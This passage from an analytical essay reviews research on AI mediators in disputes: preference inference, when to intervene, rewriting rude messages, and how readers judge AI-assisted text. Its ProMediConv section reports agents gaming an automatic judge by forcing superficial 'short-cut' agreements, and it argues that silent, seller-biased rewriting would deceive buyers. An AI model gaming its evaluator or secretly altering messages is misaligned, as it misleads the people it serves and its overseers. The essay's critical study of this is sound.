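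So prompts can remove the flattery, but we don't know whether this makes users more flexible, because Bergen and Kraus give no importance ratings for Study 2. That study also had no new group with human mediators. The students' confidence in negotiating still rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41 out of 5. Their trust in the mediator rose from 3.00 to 3.41, which was not statistically significant, though a study this small could easily miss a real gain of that size. Bergen and Kraus suspect a trade-off, since people used to agreeable assistants may find a more demanding one jarring.

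### Inferring what people don't reveal

During the negotiation, people often have good reasons to hide their priorities, so an agent has to infer them from offers and wording. Older programs relied on the offers, starting with a probability for each possible set of preferences and updating it with Bayes' rule after every proposal. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) describes a method that keeps this calculation but adds an LLM to pick out cues in the conversation and convert them into a form the calculation can use.

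Suppose a mediating agent thinks it equally likely that the camera buyer mainly wants a working lens by Saturday or mainly wants money back. Then the buyer asks, "How fast could a shop fix it?" If 60% of buyers who want the lens would ask this, and 20% of those who want the money, the probability that this buyer wants the lens becomes

P(lens | question) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

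The arithmetic is easy. The difficulty lies in the 60% and the 20%, which depend on what the question means in this conversation.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested how well LLMs interpret such cues in a setting where the right answers were known. Pairs of LLM agents held 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, and each agent had a secret table of points showing how much each issue was worth to it. Using these fixed transcripts, the researchers then asked a model, in the role of one negotiator, to name the other side's top priority. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did about as well (53.8%) in the role of someone who had only read the transcript.

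In a further test, the model read identical transcripts but was assigned different priorities of its own. When its priorities matched those of the party it was judging, it named the right one 66.6% of the time. When they were reversed, it did so 51.6% of the time. Only the model's own priorities had changed, so it was evidently using them to fill gaps in the evidence. Its confidence was little help in spotting these errors, averaging 0.54 when it was right and 0.52 when it was wrong.

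This kind of projection is an obvious danger for a delegate, whose prompt contains its principal's priorities. A third-party mediator has no stake, but every reader in the experiment did, so the results don't show how well a neutral reader would do. Li and colleagues also don't name their models, and the negotiators were LLMs, which may hint at things differently than people do.

The failures were hard to see from outside because the agents were polite and reached agreement in 96.2% of the negotiations. A marketplace that judged its agent by the number of settlements would not notice them. Yet both sides always wanted the same thing on one of the five issues, and 76.6% of the deals missed the best option for that issue.

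Correct inferences don't always lead to good decisions. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told LLM negotiators what the other side valued. The negotiators took this into account early in their reasoning, but they didn't reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) compares versions of a small model trained to negotiate. Those that better predicted the other side's next action also negotiated better, whereas accuracy about the other side's private preferences made little difference.

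*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested both skills using real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. First, 14 models read part of a conversation and chose the correct description of what a speaker believed, wanted, intended, felt or knew, or how far they trusted the other person. Most chose correctly at least 80% of the time. Next, the models saw only the description and had to pick which of four continuations fitted it. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing. Gemini 3 Pro reached about 83%, and a human expert answered all 20 questions in a sample correctly.

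An agent in a live dispute would normally be able to read the conversation, and the models did better as Yadav and colleagues restored the context. Models newer than Gemini 3 Pro have also appeared, so many current models may pass this test. Prediction is still worth testing separately, because an agent that decides when to speak needs some idea of what will happen if it stays silent.

### A test with simulated negotiators

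*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for mediators that choose when to speak. All the negotiators in it were simulated participants, which are LLMs that play human parties. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 for this because its conversations seemed the most natural.

The test uses six training cases from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard, with three to six parties each. In one case, a health-care organisation and a drug company argue over the price of a new antidepressant, and in another, several states share a river during a drought. Each party has a ranking of the options on every topic. The whole group also gets one of three conflict modes or, in a fourth setting, none. Competing parties hold firm positions, avoiding parties put off contentious topics until they have settled the easier ones, and accommodating parties are ready to cooperate.

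The mediator has the first chance to speak on every turn. If it passes, each party privately produces a thought, with a score for how strongly that party is motivated to voice it. The party with the highest score then speaks.

An algorithm tracks how close the group is to consensus:

1. It starts from the preferences that each party received.
2. After each message, GPT-4.1 extracts the speaker's attitude to every topic in it. Attitudes to topics that the speaker didn't mention stay the same.
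3. For each topic, GPT-4.1 rates the agreement between pairs of parties from 0 to 1 on five aspects: their goals, their understanding of the problem, the terms, their willingness to compromise and their way of reaching decisions.
4. The algorithm averages these ratings into a score for the group.

Three of the test's measures use this score. *Consensus change* is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. *Response latency* is the number of turns from the point when consensus is about to fall by more than 0.1 within ten turns until the mediator next speaks. It is infinite if the mediator never speaks. *Mediator effectiveness* is the trend in agreement on a topic over the five turns after an intervention minus the trend over the five turns before it. If agreement on the drug's price was falling by 0.02 per turn and then rises by 0.01 per turn, the intervention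 scores 0.03.

The researchers compared two mediators, both based on GPT-4.1. The generic one had simple prompts about when and how to intervene. The "socially intelligent" one looked for four kinds of trouble (conflicting perceptions, negative emotions, faulty reasoning and breakdowns in communication) and rated how urgently it should step in. If the rating passed a threshold, it drafted three strategies and used the most promising. The table shows the change in consensus, in percentage points, averaged over 30 conversations for each combination.

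| Conflict mode of the parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.74 | 20.13 | 22.59 |
| Avoiding | 17.49 | 14.31 | 13.25 |
| None assigned | 11.36 | 10.93 | 11.39 |
| Competing (the "hard" setting) | 6.83 | 7.01 | 10.65 |

In the hard setting, the socially intelligent mediator achieved a consensus change of 10.65 points, compared with 7.01 for the generic mediator, which did barely better than no mediator. When the parties were avoidant, both mediators did worse than no mediator, perhaps because they kept bringing up topics that the parties had sensibly left for later. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error, so some of these gaps could be noise.

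In the hard setting, the socially intelligent mediator also had a shorter response latency than the generic one, 3.71 against 15.98. These figures are difficult to interpret because they are given in seconds, while the definition of latency counts turns. The generic mediator, however, scored higher on mediator effectiveness. When the researchers tried three models as the socially intelligent mediator in a single case, Claude Sonnet 4 reacted fastest and produced the smallest consensus change.

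GPT-4.1 also rated the quality of each intervention, but these ratings barely correlated with effectiveness (0.01). Liu and colleagues suggest that good mediators sometimes bring a hidden disagreement into the open, which temporarily lowers consensus. This does happen in real mediation, but the correlation would also be near zero if one of the two measures captured nothing useful.

Three students checked the automatic judges and found that GPT-4.1 had extracted the right attitude in 83.5% of 200 cases. They agreed with the algorithm 91% of the time about which of two excerpts showed more consensus, and 90% of the time about whether an intervention was poor, middling or good. The automatic judgments of these transcripts are therefore fairly accurate, but the checks don't show whether real negotiators would respond to a mediator as Claude does.

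### Three rules for when to speak

The simplest timing rule is for the agent to speak when a score for how much the conversation needs help passes a threshold. The socially intelligent mediator works this way, as does the one in the live experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026). There, a small model rates the need to intervene from 1 to 10 and calls a larger model if the rating is above 7. Such a rule takes little computation and is easy to adjust. But it reacts to how things look now, so the agent may interrupt a tense moment that would have passed without help.

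Other systems forecast whether a conversation will turn hostile later. In the standard test, a model reads an online discussion one comment at a time. It has to raise an alarm before anybody makes a personal attack, or stay silent to the end if nobody does. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025) explains how to get a probability out of an LLM for this purpose. The prompt asks whether the conversation will derail, and the program compares the raw scores that the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer:

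p = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

With scores of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", p is 0.73. The system raises the alarm as soon as p exceeds a fixed threshold.

*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compared the best such model with nine volunteers on 84 discussions from Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit. By their second round, the volunteers were about as accurate as the model overall, but they raised a false alarm in 15.6% of the civil discussions, compared with 36.2% for the model. On average, they raised the alarm at a lower level of tension than the model did, by the model's own estimate, so they weren't simply more cautious. They raised fewer false alarms because they held back when a discussion was about to calm down. Tension dropped immediately after 24% of the volunteers' alarms and 61% of the model's.

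Kim and colleagues then gave the model a way to delay an alarm too. When p exceeds the threshold, an LLM writes ten possible next replies and the forecaster evaluates each one. If at least eight of them bring p back down, the system waits for the real reply. On the full test set, this reduced false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil discussions, with accuracy unchanged at 70.9%. It also reduced the share of attacks the system caught in time from 76.1% to 68.4%. Since the test set has equal numbers of civil and hostile discussions, the system missed about one more attack for each false alarm it avoided.

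A higher threshold also reduces false alarms. Kim and colleagues tested one, even using the test data to help choose it, and it caught 66.8% of attacks at the same false alarm rate as the simulated replies. The simulated replies caught less than two percentage points more. Waiting looks better on a forum where most discussions stay civil. If 50 out of 1,000 discussions turned hostile and the error rates stayed the same, waiting would prevent about 72 false alarms but miss about four more attacks.

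Simulating ten replies at every tense moment also takes time and money. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) argues that LLMs are already too slow and expensive to moderate busy platforms in real time. Forecasting personal attacks also doesn't help when a conversation is polite but deadlocked.

The timing rules can also be learned from experience. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) started with 144 groups of three real people. Each group discussed a contested policy, negotiated with unequal bargaining power over up to $10, and tried to agree on a charity. An AI facilitator with hand-written prompts took part in all 432 conversations.

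The researchers' learning method, GUIDE, then built a playbook from these conversations. One LLM drew lessons from the transcripts, the participants' feedback and the results, and another turned the lessons into rules for an initially empty playbook. After each revision, an LLM judge compared what the agent would do under the old and new versions at the same points in a conversation. Its verdicts counted for or against the rules behind each decision, and the system removed harmful or unused rules. The finished playbook has 53 rules.

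Most of the improvement came from specifying when to use familiar techniques. Under the playbook, the facilitator stays silent during rapid exchanges and when one participant has just asked another a question, and it waits longer after a controversial claim. When it speaks, it usually asks one person one question. The software also discards a draft if somebody posts before it is ready, so the facilitator never replies to an outdated version of the conversation.

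The researchers tried the playbook on 154 new groups in 462 conversations. The facilitator spoke 4.0 times per conversation, down from 5.3, and used 29.0% fewer words. Participants reported less friction (1.42 on a five-point scale, down from 1.60) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. This is better evidence about timing than ProMediate offers, because real people took part. But the researchers compared two separate studies rather than randomly assigning groups to a facilitator, and participants in the second study expected less of AI facilitators from the start.

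The new groups also did a little worse on the tasks. They agreed on a charity in 83.8% of cases, compared with 88.2% before, and produced a valid division of the money in 76.8%, compared with 84.6%. Each difference could be due to chance, but they still make it hard to conclude that the quieter facilitator was just as useful.

### What mistakes in timing cost

Where to set a threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the probability of a fight, *m* the cost of failing to prevent one and *n* the cost of a needless interruption. If intervening always works, the agent should speak when *p* × *m* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *n*, which means when

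*p* > *n* / (*n* + *m*)

If a fight is three times as bad as a needless interruption, the agent should speak once the probability of a fight, *p*, exceeds 0.25. If its interventions prevent only half the fights, the threshold rises to 0.4. An agent whose interventions usually don't help should therefore keep quiet more often, even in a bad-tempered conversation.

Speaking too often causes problems that people notice. In the first GUIDE study, participants described the facilitator with the hand-written prompts as rushed and pushy, and some complained that it followed up with one or two members and ignored the rest. Kim and colleagues warn that false alarms erode users' trust, overwhelm moderators and disturb discussions that would have recovered, and that needless interventions can suppress legitimate disagreement or minority views. In an earlier study they cite, 62% of users called false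 alarms a common problem. In the camera dispute, a mediator that proposes a cooling-off period just as the two sides are nearing agreement on 30 dollars may restart the quarrel.

Speaking too late is a bigger risk for a mediator in a shared chat than for an editor. The mediator usually sees "I know your type" at the same time as the buyer does, and by then it can only try to repair the damage.

Silence can do harm in friendly groups too. Liu, Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that the judge that shaped the GUIDE playbook assessed each moment separately, so it could reward restraint every time without accounting for the effect of a long silence. Participants in their second study rated the facilitator lower on making the discussion productive, although participants' lower expectations explain part of that. Such ratings aren't a reliable guide to timing either. In earlier live studies, including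 one by Parisi and colleagues in which groups allocated money to charities, people liked having an AI facilitator even though it rarely improved consensus.

In legal mediation, the mediator leads the conversation and speaks about every other turn, so it has to judge when to move to the next stage rather than when to speak. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 972 Chinese cases from published books on mediation and used an LLM to reconstruct them as dialogues. The disputes concern neighbours, wages, marriages and land, among other things. Each dialogue goes through stages of understanding, intercession and reconciliation, though a mediator may return to the first stage if someone needs reassurance.

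The researchers sorted the mediators' moves into 11 categories, including asking what happened, combining law with moral arguments, having one side imagine the other's position, and enlisting a friend. They also placed each party on a four-step scale, based on a psychological model of how people gradually change their behaviour. Their measure of progress, MAD, is the average number of steps the parties in a case have moved by the end, averaged over all cases. If one neighbour moves up two steps and the other doesn't move, the case scores 1.

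Wei and colleagues tested mediating agents on simulated parties, with a limit of 20 turns. An agent that picked its moves at random resolved 67.7% of the cases. The best general-purpose model without training in choosing moves resolved 85.9%, and an agent with a component trained for this resolved 90.7%. Cases with more parties took more turns and showed less progress. The tests used old models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. An automatic judge also determined which cases counted as resolved, and the trained agent had learned from similar automatic feedback, so part of its lead may come from learning to do what scores well with the judge.

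Some agents did exploit the judge by steering the parties to a superficial agreement and closing the case before dealing with everyone's claims, which Wei and colleagues call a "short-cut resolution". These mediations looked more efficient because they took fewer turns. The problem showed up in MAD because the parties had hardly changed their stance. MAD also correlated well (0.74) with experienced human mediators' judgments of which cases were resolved. In the camera dispute, such an agent might get both sides to accept a $20 refund without asking about the wedding on Saturday or the seller's rating.

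## Rewriting messages that break a norm

An agent that sees the camera seller's message before the buyer does can show the seller a calmer version and let them decide whether to send it, or it can send the calmer version without asking. Researchers have built both kinds of system, and the US military has funded some of the work.

### DARPA's programme for talk across cultures

Soldiers abroad often negotiate with people whose language and customs they don't know. Translation software helps only with the language, so a correctly translated sentence can still offend. DARPA (2021) announced the Computational Cultural Understanding programme (CCU) to develop software that would detect such misunderstandings in real time and help repair them. The programme's web page, *CCU*, gives the aim as rough parity with human interpreters, who explain customs as well as words. The systems were also supposed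 to need little or no training data from a new culture.

Corvey (2021), the programme's manager, divided the research into two technical areas in *Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU)*. Sociocultural analysis identifies the norms that apply in a conversation, recognises emotions across cultures and marks the points where a conversation starts to go better or worse. Dialogue assistance uses these findings to alert an operator that something has gone wrong and to suggest other words. SRI International won a three-year, $10 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA picks SRI International to develop natural language computer processing* (2022). Monash University's *Enhancing cross-cultural dialogues with AI* describes a $5 million project to build an assistant that runs on a phone and smart glasses.

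The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, evaluated both areas. For norm detection, a system had to mark each stretch of a text or recording where a norm applied. NIST kept some norms secret, and after the evaluation the teams matched the norms their software had discovered to the secret list. *Phase 1 Evaluation Plan for Computational Cultural Understanding Program* (Fiscus, Tong and colleagues, 2023) did not yet include a score for whether a system could tell a kept norm from a broken one, which is what a rewriting agent most needs to know.

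*Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3* (Tong, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) added that score for the last round, in January 2025, which covered Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Human assessors checked a sample of what each system had marked, and the main measure was precision, the share of marked passages that were correct. A system can get high precision by marking only the most blatant cases, so NIST also had a small part of the data fully labelled to count what the systems missed.

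In live trials of the assistant itself, an operator had to reach a set goal with a native speaker whose language and culture the operator didn't know. The operator had a human interpreter, translation software alone, or translation software plus the assistant. Comparing the last two shows what the cultural advice adds. At first, NIST estimated success from questionnaires that both speakers filled in. By 2025 an independent observer judged how far they had completed the task, which is a better measure because both people can be satisfied with a pleasant conversation that settled nothing. The plans describe these trials but don't report how close the assistant came to matching the interpreter. NIST's *Past Projects* gives 2025 as the programme's last year.

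CIRANO, a system that came out of CCU, extends an interpreting system that US special operations forces use when they have no human interpreter. Schendel and Kerlin tried it out on language students in *An Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Tool for Real-Time Intercultural Competence Instruction*. Each speaker has a phone. The English speaker's phone shows a transcript, warnings about possible breaches of etiquette and sometimes a suggested rephrasing. CIRANO translates only when the speaker signals, so the speaker has time to reconsider. The other person's phone shows only the transcript and the translation.

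CIRANO therefore edits on the English speaker's behalf. It also alerts that speaker when the other person sounds angry or tired, but gives the other person no such help. Schendel and Kerlin recommend giving both people the same information when the tool is used for teaching.

In March 2025, 19 students of Mandarin each spoke English with a Chinese teacher for about ten minutes through CIRANO. Nine tried to persuade the teacher to change some feedback, and ten had to decline a friend's invitation without damaging the friendship. Eighty percent of the students said they had adjusted their approach because of the suggestions, and 68% said the warnings helped them understand Chinese norms. But the students found the warnings formulaic and wanted to know what had triggered them. They also spent most of the conversation looking at the phone. Some changed their tone until CIRANO rated their emotion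 as more neutral, which may prevent offence but also makes it harder to tell what people feel. Since no group used translation alone, the pilot can't show whether the warnings improved the conversations.

### How the remediator chooses its words

The annotators of RENOVI, the Chinese dialogue collection, judged whether a rewritten line fitted the norm. Three researchers at Monash, Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, judged rewrites by how the negotiation turned out. They simulated negotiations as follows:

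1. One LLM plays a seller and another plays a buyer. On each of the seller's turns, the program tosses a weighted coin. With a probability of 0.4, the seller receives a few examples of norm-breaking lines and writes one of its own.
2. A third LLM, the remediator, rewrites the offending line.
3. The new line enters the conversation, and a moderator program checks whether the negotiation is over.
4. If it isn't, the buyer replies and the seller has another turn.

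The buyer never sees the original line and never breaks a norm. The negotiations were about a product, a house or a salary. In the salary negotiations, a job seeker took the seller's place. GPT-3.5 played both parties, and all the negotiations were in Chinese because it would probably have refused to be offensive in English.

The remediator needs no training of its own. Its prompt contains eight examples of offending lines with their rewrites, and the model imitates them. Everything therefore depends on the choice of examples. Hua and colleagues choose them by *value impact*, the average gain in the outcome when an example is added to the prompt. To estimate it, they run a new negotiation up to an offending line. The remediator rewrites that line once with a plain prompt and once with the example in the prompt, and the negotiation continues separately from each version. An LLM then assesses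 both endings, and the program computes a reward, R, for each:

R = 0.7 × price + 0.1 × deal + 0.1 × trust + 0.1 × relationship

The price runs from 0 to 1 across the possible range. The deal term is 1 if the parties agree and −1 if they don't. Trust and relationship are each 1 if they improved, 0 if they stayed the same and −1 if they got worse.

Suppose the negotiation with the plain rewrite ends in a deal at a price of 0.5, with trust and relationship unchanged. With the example in the prompt, the price is 0.6 and trust has improved:

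R(plain) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.45

R(with example) = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.62

The example is worth 0.17 in this negotiation, and its value impact is the average of such differences over many negotiations. The best single examples don't necessarily make the best set, so the program starts with the highest-scoring examples, swaps in lower-ranked ones and keeps the combination with the highest value impact. When two swaps in a row make the set worse, it stops trying to replace that example.

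With this method, nobody has to write a model answer or grade a rewrite. But the estimates are noisy because the researchers ran each version of a negotiation to its end only once. If the simulated buyer happens to walk away from one version and not the other, the deal term alone changes R by 0.2, more than the whole gain in the example above.

The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal, with GPT-3.5 as the remediator.

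| Condition | Product | House | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller never breaks a norm | 90 | 78 | 90 |
| Violations, no rewriting | 74 | 60 | 80 |
| Rewriting with a plain prompt | 76 | 66 | 84 |
| Rewriting with the most similar past examples | 80 | 76 | 86 |
| Rewriting with examples chosen by value impact | 82 | 76 | 90 |

Hua and colleagues compare their method with the strongest rival, which picks examples that resemble the current conversation. Their best results come from two different topics. In salary negotiations, they report that the success rate rose from 86% with the rival method to 90% with theirs. In product sales, the share of negotiations that improved the relationship, their measure of achieving social goals, rose from 82% to 85%. Success in the house negotiations stayed at 76%, and the relationship score for salary negotiations fell from 76% to 75%.

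Each topic had only 100 test negotiations, so a gain of four points could easily be chance. Rewriting itself had a much clearer benefit. Averaged over the three topics, 71% of negotiations succeeded when the offending lines went through unchanged, compared with 81% when they were rewritten with the most similar examples and 83% when they were rewritten with value impact. When the seller never gave offence, 86% succeeded. Rewriting therefore recovered most of the deals lost to rudeness, at least among simulated negotiators.

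Real buyers might react differently from GPT-3.5, which is also long out of date. Even with a better model, the simulation would not test whether the remediator can find violations, because every offending line was marked in advance. About 44% of the simulated turns also contained a violation, whereas real conversations seem to be far more polite. Sahu, Som and colleagues (2025), in *MINDS*, collected 31 conversations between an English speaker and a speaker of Mandarin or Spanish, and annotators found few violations, mostly in criticism and disagreement.

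When fewer messages break a norm, a larger share of a rewriting agent's changes are to harmless ones. Consider a hypothetical detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of harmless lines. If 44% of 1,000 lines break a norm, it would flag 352 correctly and 56 wrongly. If only 5% do, it would flag 40 correctly and 95 wrongly, so most of the agent's rewrites would change lines that were fine.

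### A reward that favours the seller

The price has a weight of 0.7 in the remediator's reward, and a higher price always counts as better, which is good for the seller and bad for the buyer. In the product sales, the average price was $38.14 when the offending lines went through unchanged and $42.20 when the remediator rewrote them with examples chosen by value impact. The simulated buyers paid about $4 more because they didn't know how the seller had talked to them.

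A rewrite can even score well by doing harm. Take one that raises the price from 0.5 to 0.8 but damages both trust and the relationship:

R = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.46

This is slightly higher than the 0.45 for the plain rewrite, which damaged neither. An example that often produced such results would have a positive value impact and could end up in the prompt.

With this reward, the remediator is an editor working for the seller, although Hua and colleagues call it a third party. That is acceptable if the buyer knows it, just as it is acceptable for a seller to hire a copywriter. But a marketplace that offered the remediator to both sides as a neutral service would deceive its buyers, even if every rewritten sentence was polite and accurate.

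To make the mediator neutral, the designer would have to remove price from the reward, at least when price is the only issue and one side's gain is the other's loss. The example that scored 0.17 would then score 0.1, all of it from trust. The remaining terms also need care, because the deal term counts every agreement as a success, even one the buyer would have been wise to refuse, and trust is only good when the person trusted deserves it.

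### A separate chat for each reader

The *Intersubjective Model of AI-mediated Communication* takes rewriting much further. Two people, Alice and Bob, each chat with an agent that stands in for the other. If Alice writes that she went to the cinema yesterday, her agent extracts the fact and the date and passes them to Bob's agent, which stores them. When it fits their conversation, Bob's agent tells him, in Alice's name, that she went to a movie theatre, but he never sees her original sentence.

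The designer decides what each agent extracts and how it talks. To bridge a generation gap, the agents could put the same content into a teenager's words for one person and an eighty-year-old's for the other. For two people who tend to quarrel about politics, they could leave out the emotional outbursts and pass on only the core arguments, phrased with empathy. In this model, some differences between the message sent and the message received are deliberate. The paper calls these "modulation", whereas traditional theories of communication treat any difference as an error.

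In the camera dispute, such a pair could turn "Not a cent" into a sympathetic explanation of why the seller doesn't think a refund is due. The agents could also deliver it an hour later, when the buyer is in a better mood. If the buyer then thanks the seller for being understanding, the seller's agent has to decide how to handle thanks for something the seller never said.

These agents can also convey feelings that the sender doesn't have. In one design proposed for lively conversation, the agents discard how strongly each person feels and express everything with high enthusiasm. Bob may then think Alice is delighted with his plan when she was only being polite. He may act on that false belief, whereas removing an insult would just leave him knowing less about her.

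### Suggestions that the author may refuse

An agent can avoid putting words in people's mouths by asking them before it changes their messages. Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, tested this with 1,574 people, pairing those who disagreed about gun regulation for online chats. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early LLM, before sending certain messages. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite. The sender could use a suggestion, edit it or keep the original wording.

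Participants accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. The tone of the conversations improved, people rated their quality higher, and participants became more willing to respect the other side's right to its views. Their opinions on gun policy didn't shift, although editing tools can change opinions in other settings. These were one-off chats between strangers with nothing to bargain over, so writers risked little by softening a phrase. A camera seller who softens a refusal may get a worse deal.

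Later systems have used the same approach across languages. In *SADAS* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2024), an English speaker wearing a HoloLens headset talks to a Mandarin speaker while software translates each sentence and checks it for norm violations. If a violation could seriously hurt the relationship, the headset displays the plain translation, a rewritten version and the reason for the change, and the speaker chooses between the two versions. If the violation seems minor, the software sends the rewrite automatically.

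SADAS found 117 serious violations in 40 role-played conversations, and the speakers chose the rewrite for 56 of them (48%). They were told to choose it only if it was more appropriate than the translation and kept the meaning. For the other 61, they thought the rewrite failed at least one of these conditions or the original had been fine.

SADAS also detected 25 minor violations and sent those rewrites without anyone checking them. If they were unsatisfactory at the same rate as the others, about 13 shouldn't have been sent. The true number may be lower because minor faults may be easier to fix, and current models would certainly write better Chinese than GPT-3.5 did. But even with a better model, the system would ask for consent based only on how offensive the original is, when the speaker also cares how much the rewrite changes what they said. For example, softening "Not a cent" removes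 only a little rudeness but reopens the question of payment.

Silent rewriting has the practical advantage of speed. SADAS took 6.7 seconds on average to handle a minor violation, compared with 1.5 seconds when it had nothing to fix, and having the speaker read two versions and choose one takes even longer. The students who used CIRANO lost eye contact for the same reason. Suggestions suit written messages, where a ten-second pause rarely matters, much better than speech.

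### What the recipient loses

Removing the anger from a message can also remove information. When the seller writes "You scratched it yourself and now you want a free camera", the buyer learns that the seller feels accused of cheating and probably won't be moved by a second polite request. The buyer might then send a photo of the lens, apologise for the tone of the first complaint, or give up and go to the marketplace. A calm statement that the lens had no scratch when it was sold gives the buyer less reason to do any of these.

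The loss is greatest when the original message is a warning about its sender. Someone who receives threats or repeated insults may need to block the sender, tell a friend or keep the messages as evidence. An agent that turns all these messages into mild complaints leaves the person in contact with somebody they would otherwise avoid. "I know your type" could also be a sign of prejudice, which the buyer may want to report.

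A softened refusal can cause problems for both sides, even when each responds reasonably to the wording they see. The buyer may put off a repair that has to be done before Saturday's wedding, and the seller, who thinks the matter is closed, may find the buyer's next offer pushy.

Silent rewriting also makes politeness less informative, even when the sender is sincerely polite. Suppose half of all sellers are willing to settle, and 80% of the willing sellers write politely, compared with 20% of the unwilling ones. A polite message then means there is an 80% chance that the seller is willing to settle. If an agent silently makes every rude message polite, that chance drops to 50%, because willing and unwilling sellers now sound alike. Buyers who don't know about the agent will still assume 80% and will be wrong more often. Those who do know may start to distrust even messages that the agent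 left unchanged.

The buyer loses less information when the agent only suggests a rewrite. If rude sellers accept half the suggestions at random, the chance of settling is 60% after a polite message and still 20% after a rude one. In practice, acceptance is unlikely to be random. A seller who chooses the calmer version probably cares more about a good outcome than one who rejects it, so the buyer can learn something from the choice.

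People hide their anger all the time, and most friendships and workplaces depend on it. Silent rewriting is different because the sender doesn't know that the anger was hidden. People who knowingly hold back an insult can follow up in a milder tone, or at least not be surprised when the other person stays friendly. The seller whose message an agent has secretly changed can do neither, and doesn't learn how the original would have come across. When the seller and buyer meet to hand over the camera, the buyer may encounter anger that none of the messages contained.

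Suggestions don't protect the recipient completely. The seller can accept a soothing phrase to hide that they never intend to pay, just as people could before LLMs. Tired or hurried users may also accept whatever appears on the screen, which makes suggestions little different from silent rewriting. A sensible compromise is to let the agent propose changes to insults but leave refusals, deadlines and sums of money as the author wrote them. For the camera seller, the agent would suggest cutting "I know your type" and leave "Not a cent" unchanged.

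## How people judge messages that an AI helped to write

When a camera buyer reads a polite message from the seller, they judge the seller by the wording and by whether they suspect an AI chose it. In experiments, people often respond well to wording that an AI suggested, but react badly when they think an AI was involved.

### Suggested replies and rental profiles

Many people first used a writing agent in the form of suggested replies like Gmail's, which made up 12% of the messages sent through the service by 2017. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue by chat. They randomly chose, separately for each person, who would see Google's suggestions, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

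On average, 14.3% of the messages were AI suggestions, and people who could use them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Access to the suggestions was random and hidden, so the researchers could estimate their effect by comparing people whose partner had them with people whose partner didn't. A partner's suggestions made people rate that partner as more cooperative and feel closer to them.

After the chat, participants also guessed how often their partner had used suggestions. The higher the guess, the less cooperative and more domineering they found the partner. These guesses were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22), so people who typed every word themselves could still be judged less favourably. The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence for the benefit, because suspicion wasn't randomly assigned. An unpleasant chat may have made participants more likely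 to suspect that their partner had used suggestions.

The effect on language is less clear. In the first experiment, people whose partners used more suggestions wrote more positively. In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations with Google's suggestions weren't significantly more positive than those without suggestions. Deliberately negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's did, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis.

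Jakesch, Hancock and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of suspicion more directly. They asked people to rate the trustworthiness of Airbnb hosts from 0 to 100, based on profiles that were all written by humans. In the first experiment, half the participants believed that an AI had written every profile, and the other half believed that the hosts had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6.

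The penalty appeared when participants believed that a mixture of people and AI had written the profiles. One experiment used profiles that earlier readers had thought sounded either like AI or human. Compared with a group that thought hosts had written every profile, participants who believed the sources were mixed rated the AI-like profiles lower relative to the human-like ones. The drop was 3.1 points without labels, 4.4 points with labels, and 5.0 points when participants first had to guess each profile's source. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

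A likely explanation is that when every host uses the same tool, its use doesn't distinguish one host from another. When only some use it, it looks like a choice, and several participants thought that choice was lazy. The penalty might therefore shrink as AI help becomes normal, but it has not gone away. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann found in 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants that disclosing AI use reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. People with a favourable view of AI lost less trust, according to *LLM or Human?* (2026).

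An AI label seems to lower readers' opinion of the sender more than their opinion of the message. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible readers found a text. *LLM or Human?* describes another study, in which readers trusted the quality of labelled writing as much as that of unlabelled writing but thought its creator less qualified and less hard-working.

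### Why a label hurts the sender

This loss of trust has two possible explanations. Readers may take AI use as a sign that the sender is cold or calculating, or they may treat the message as weaker evidence about the sender. If the second explanation is right, labeling an unpleasant message as AI-assisted should also soften the impression it leaves. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*.

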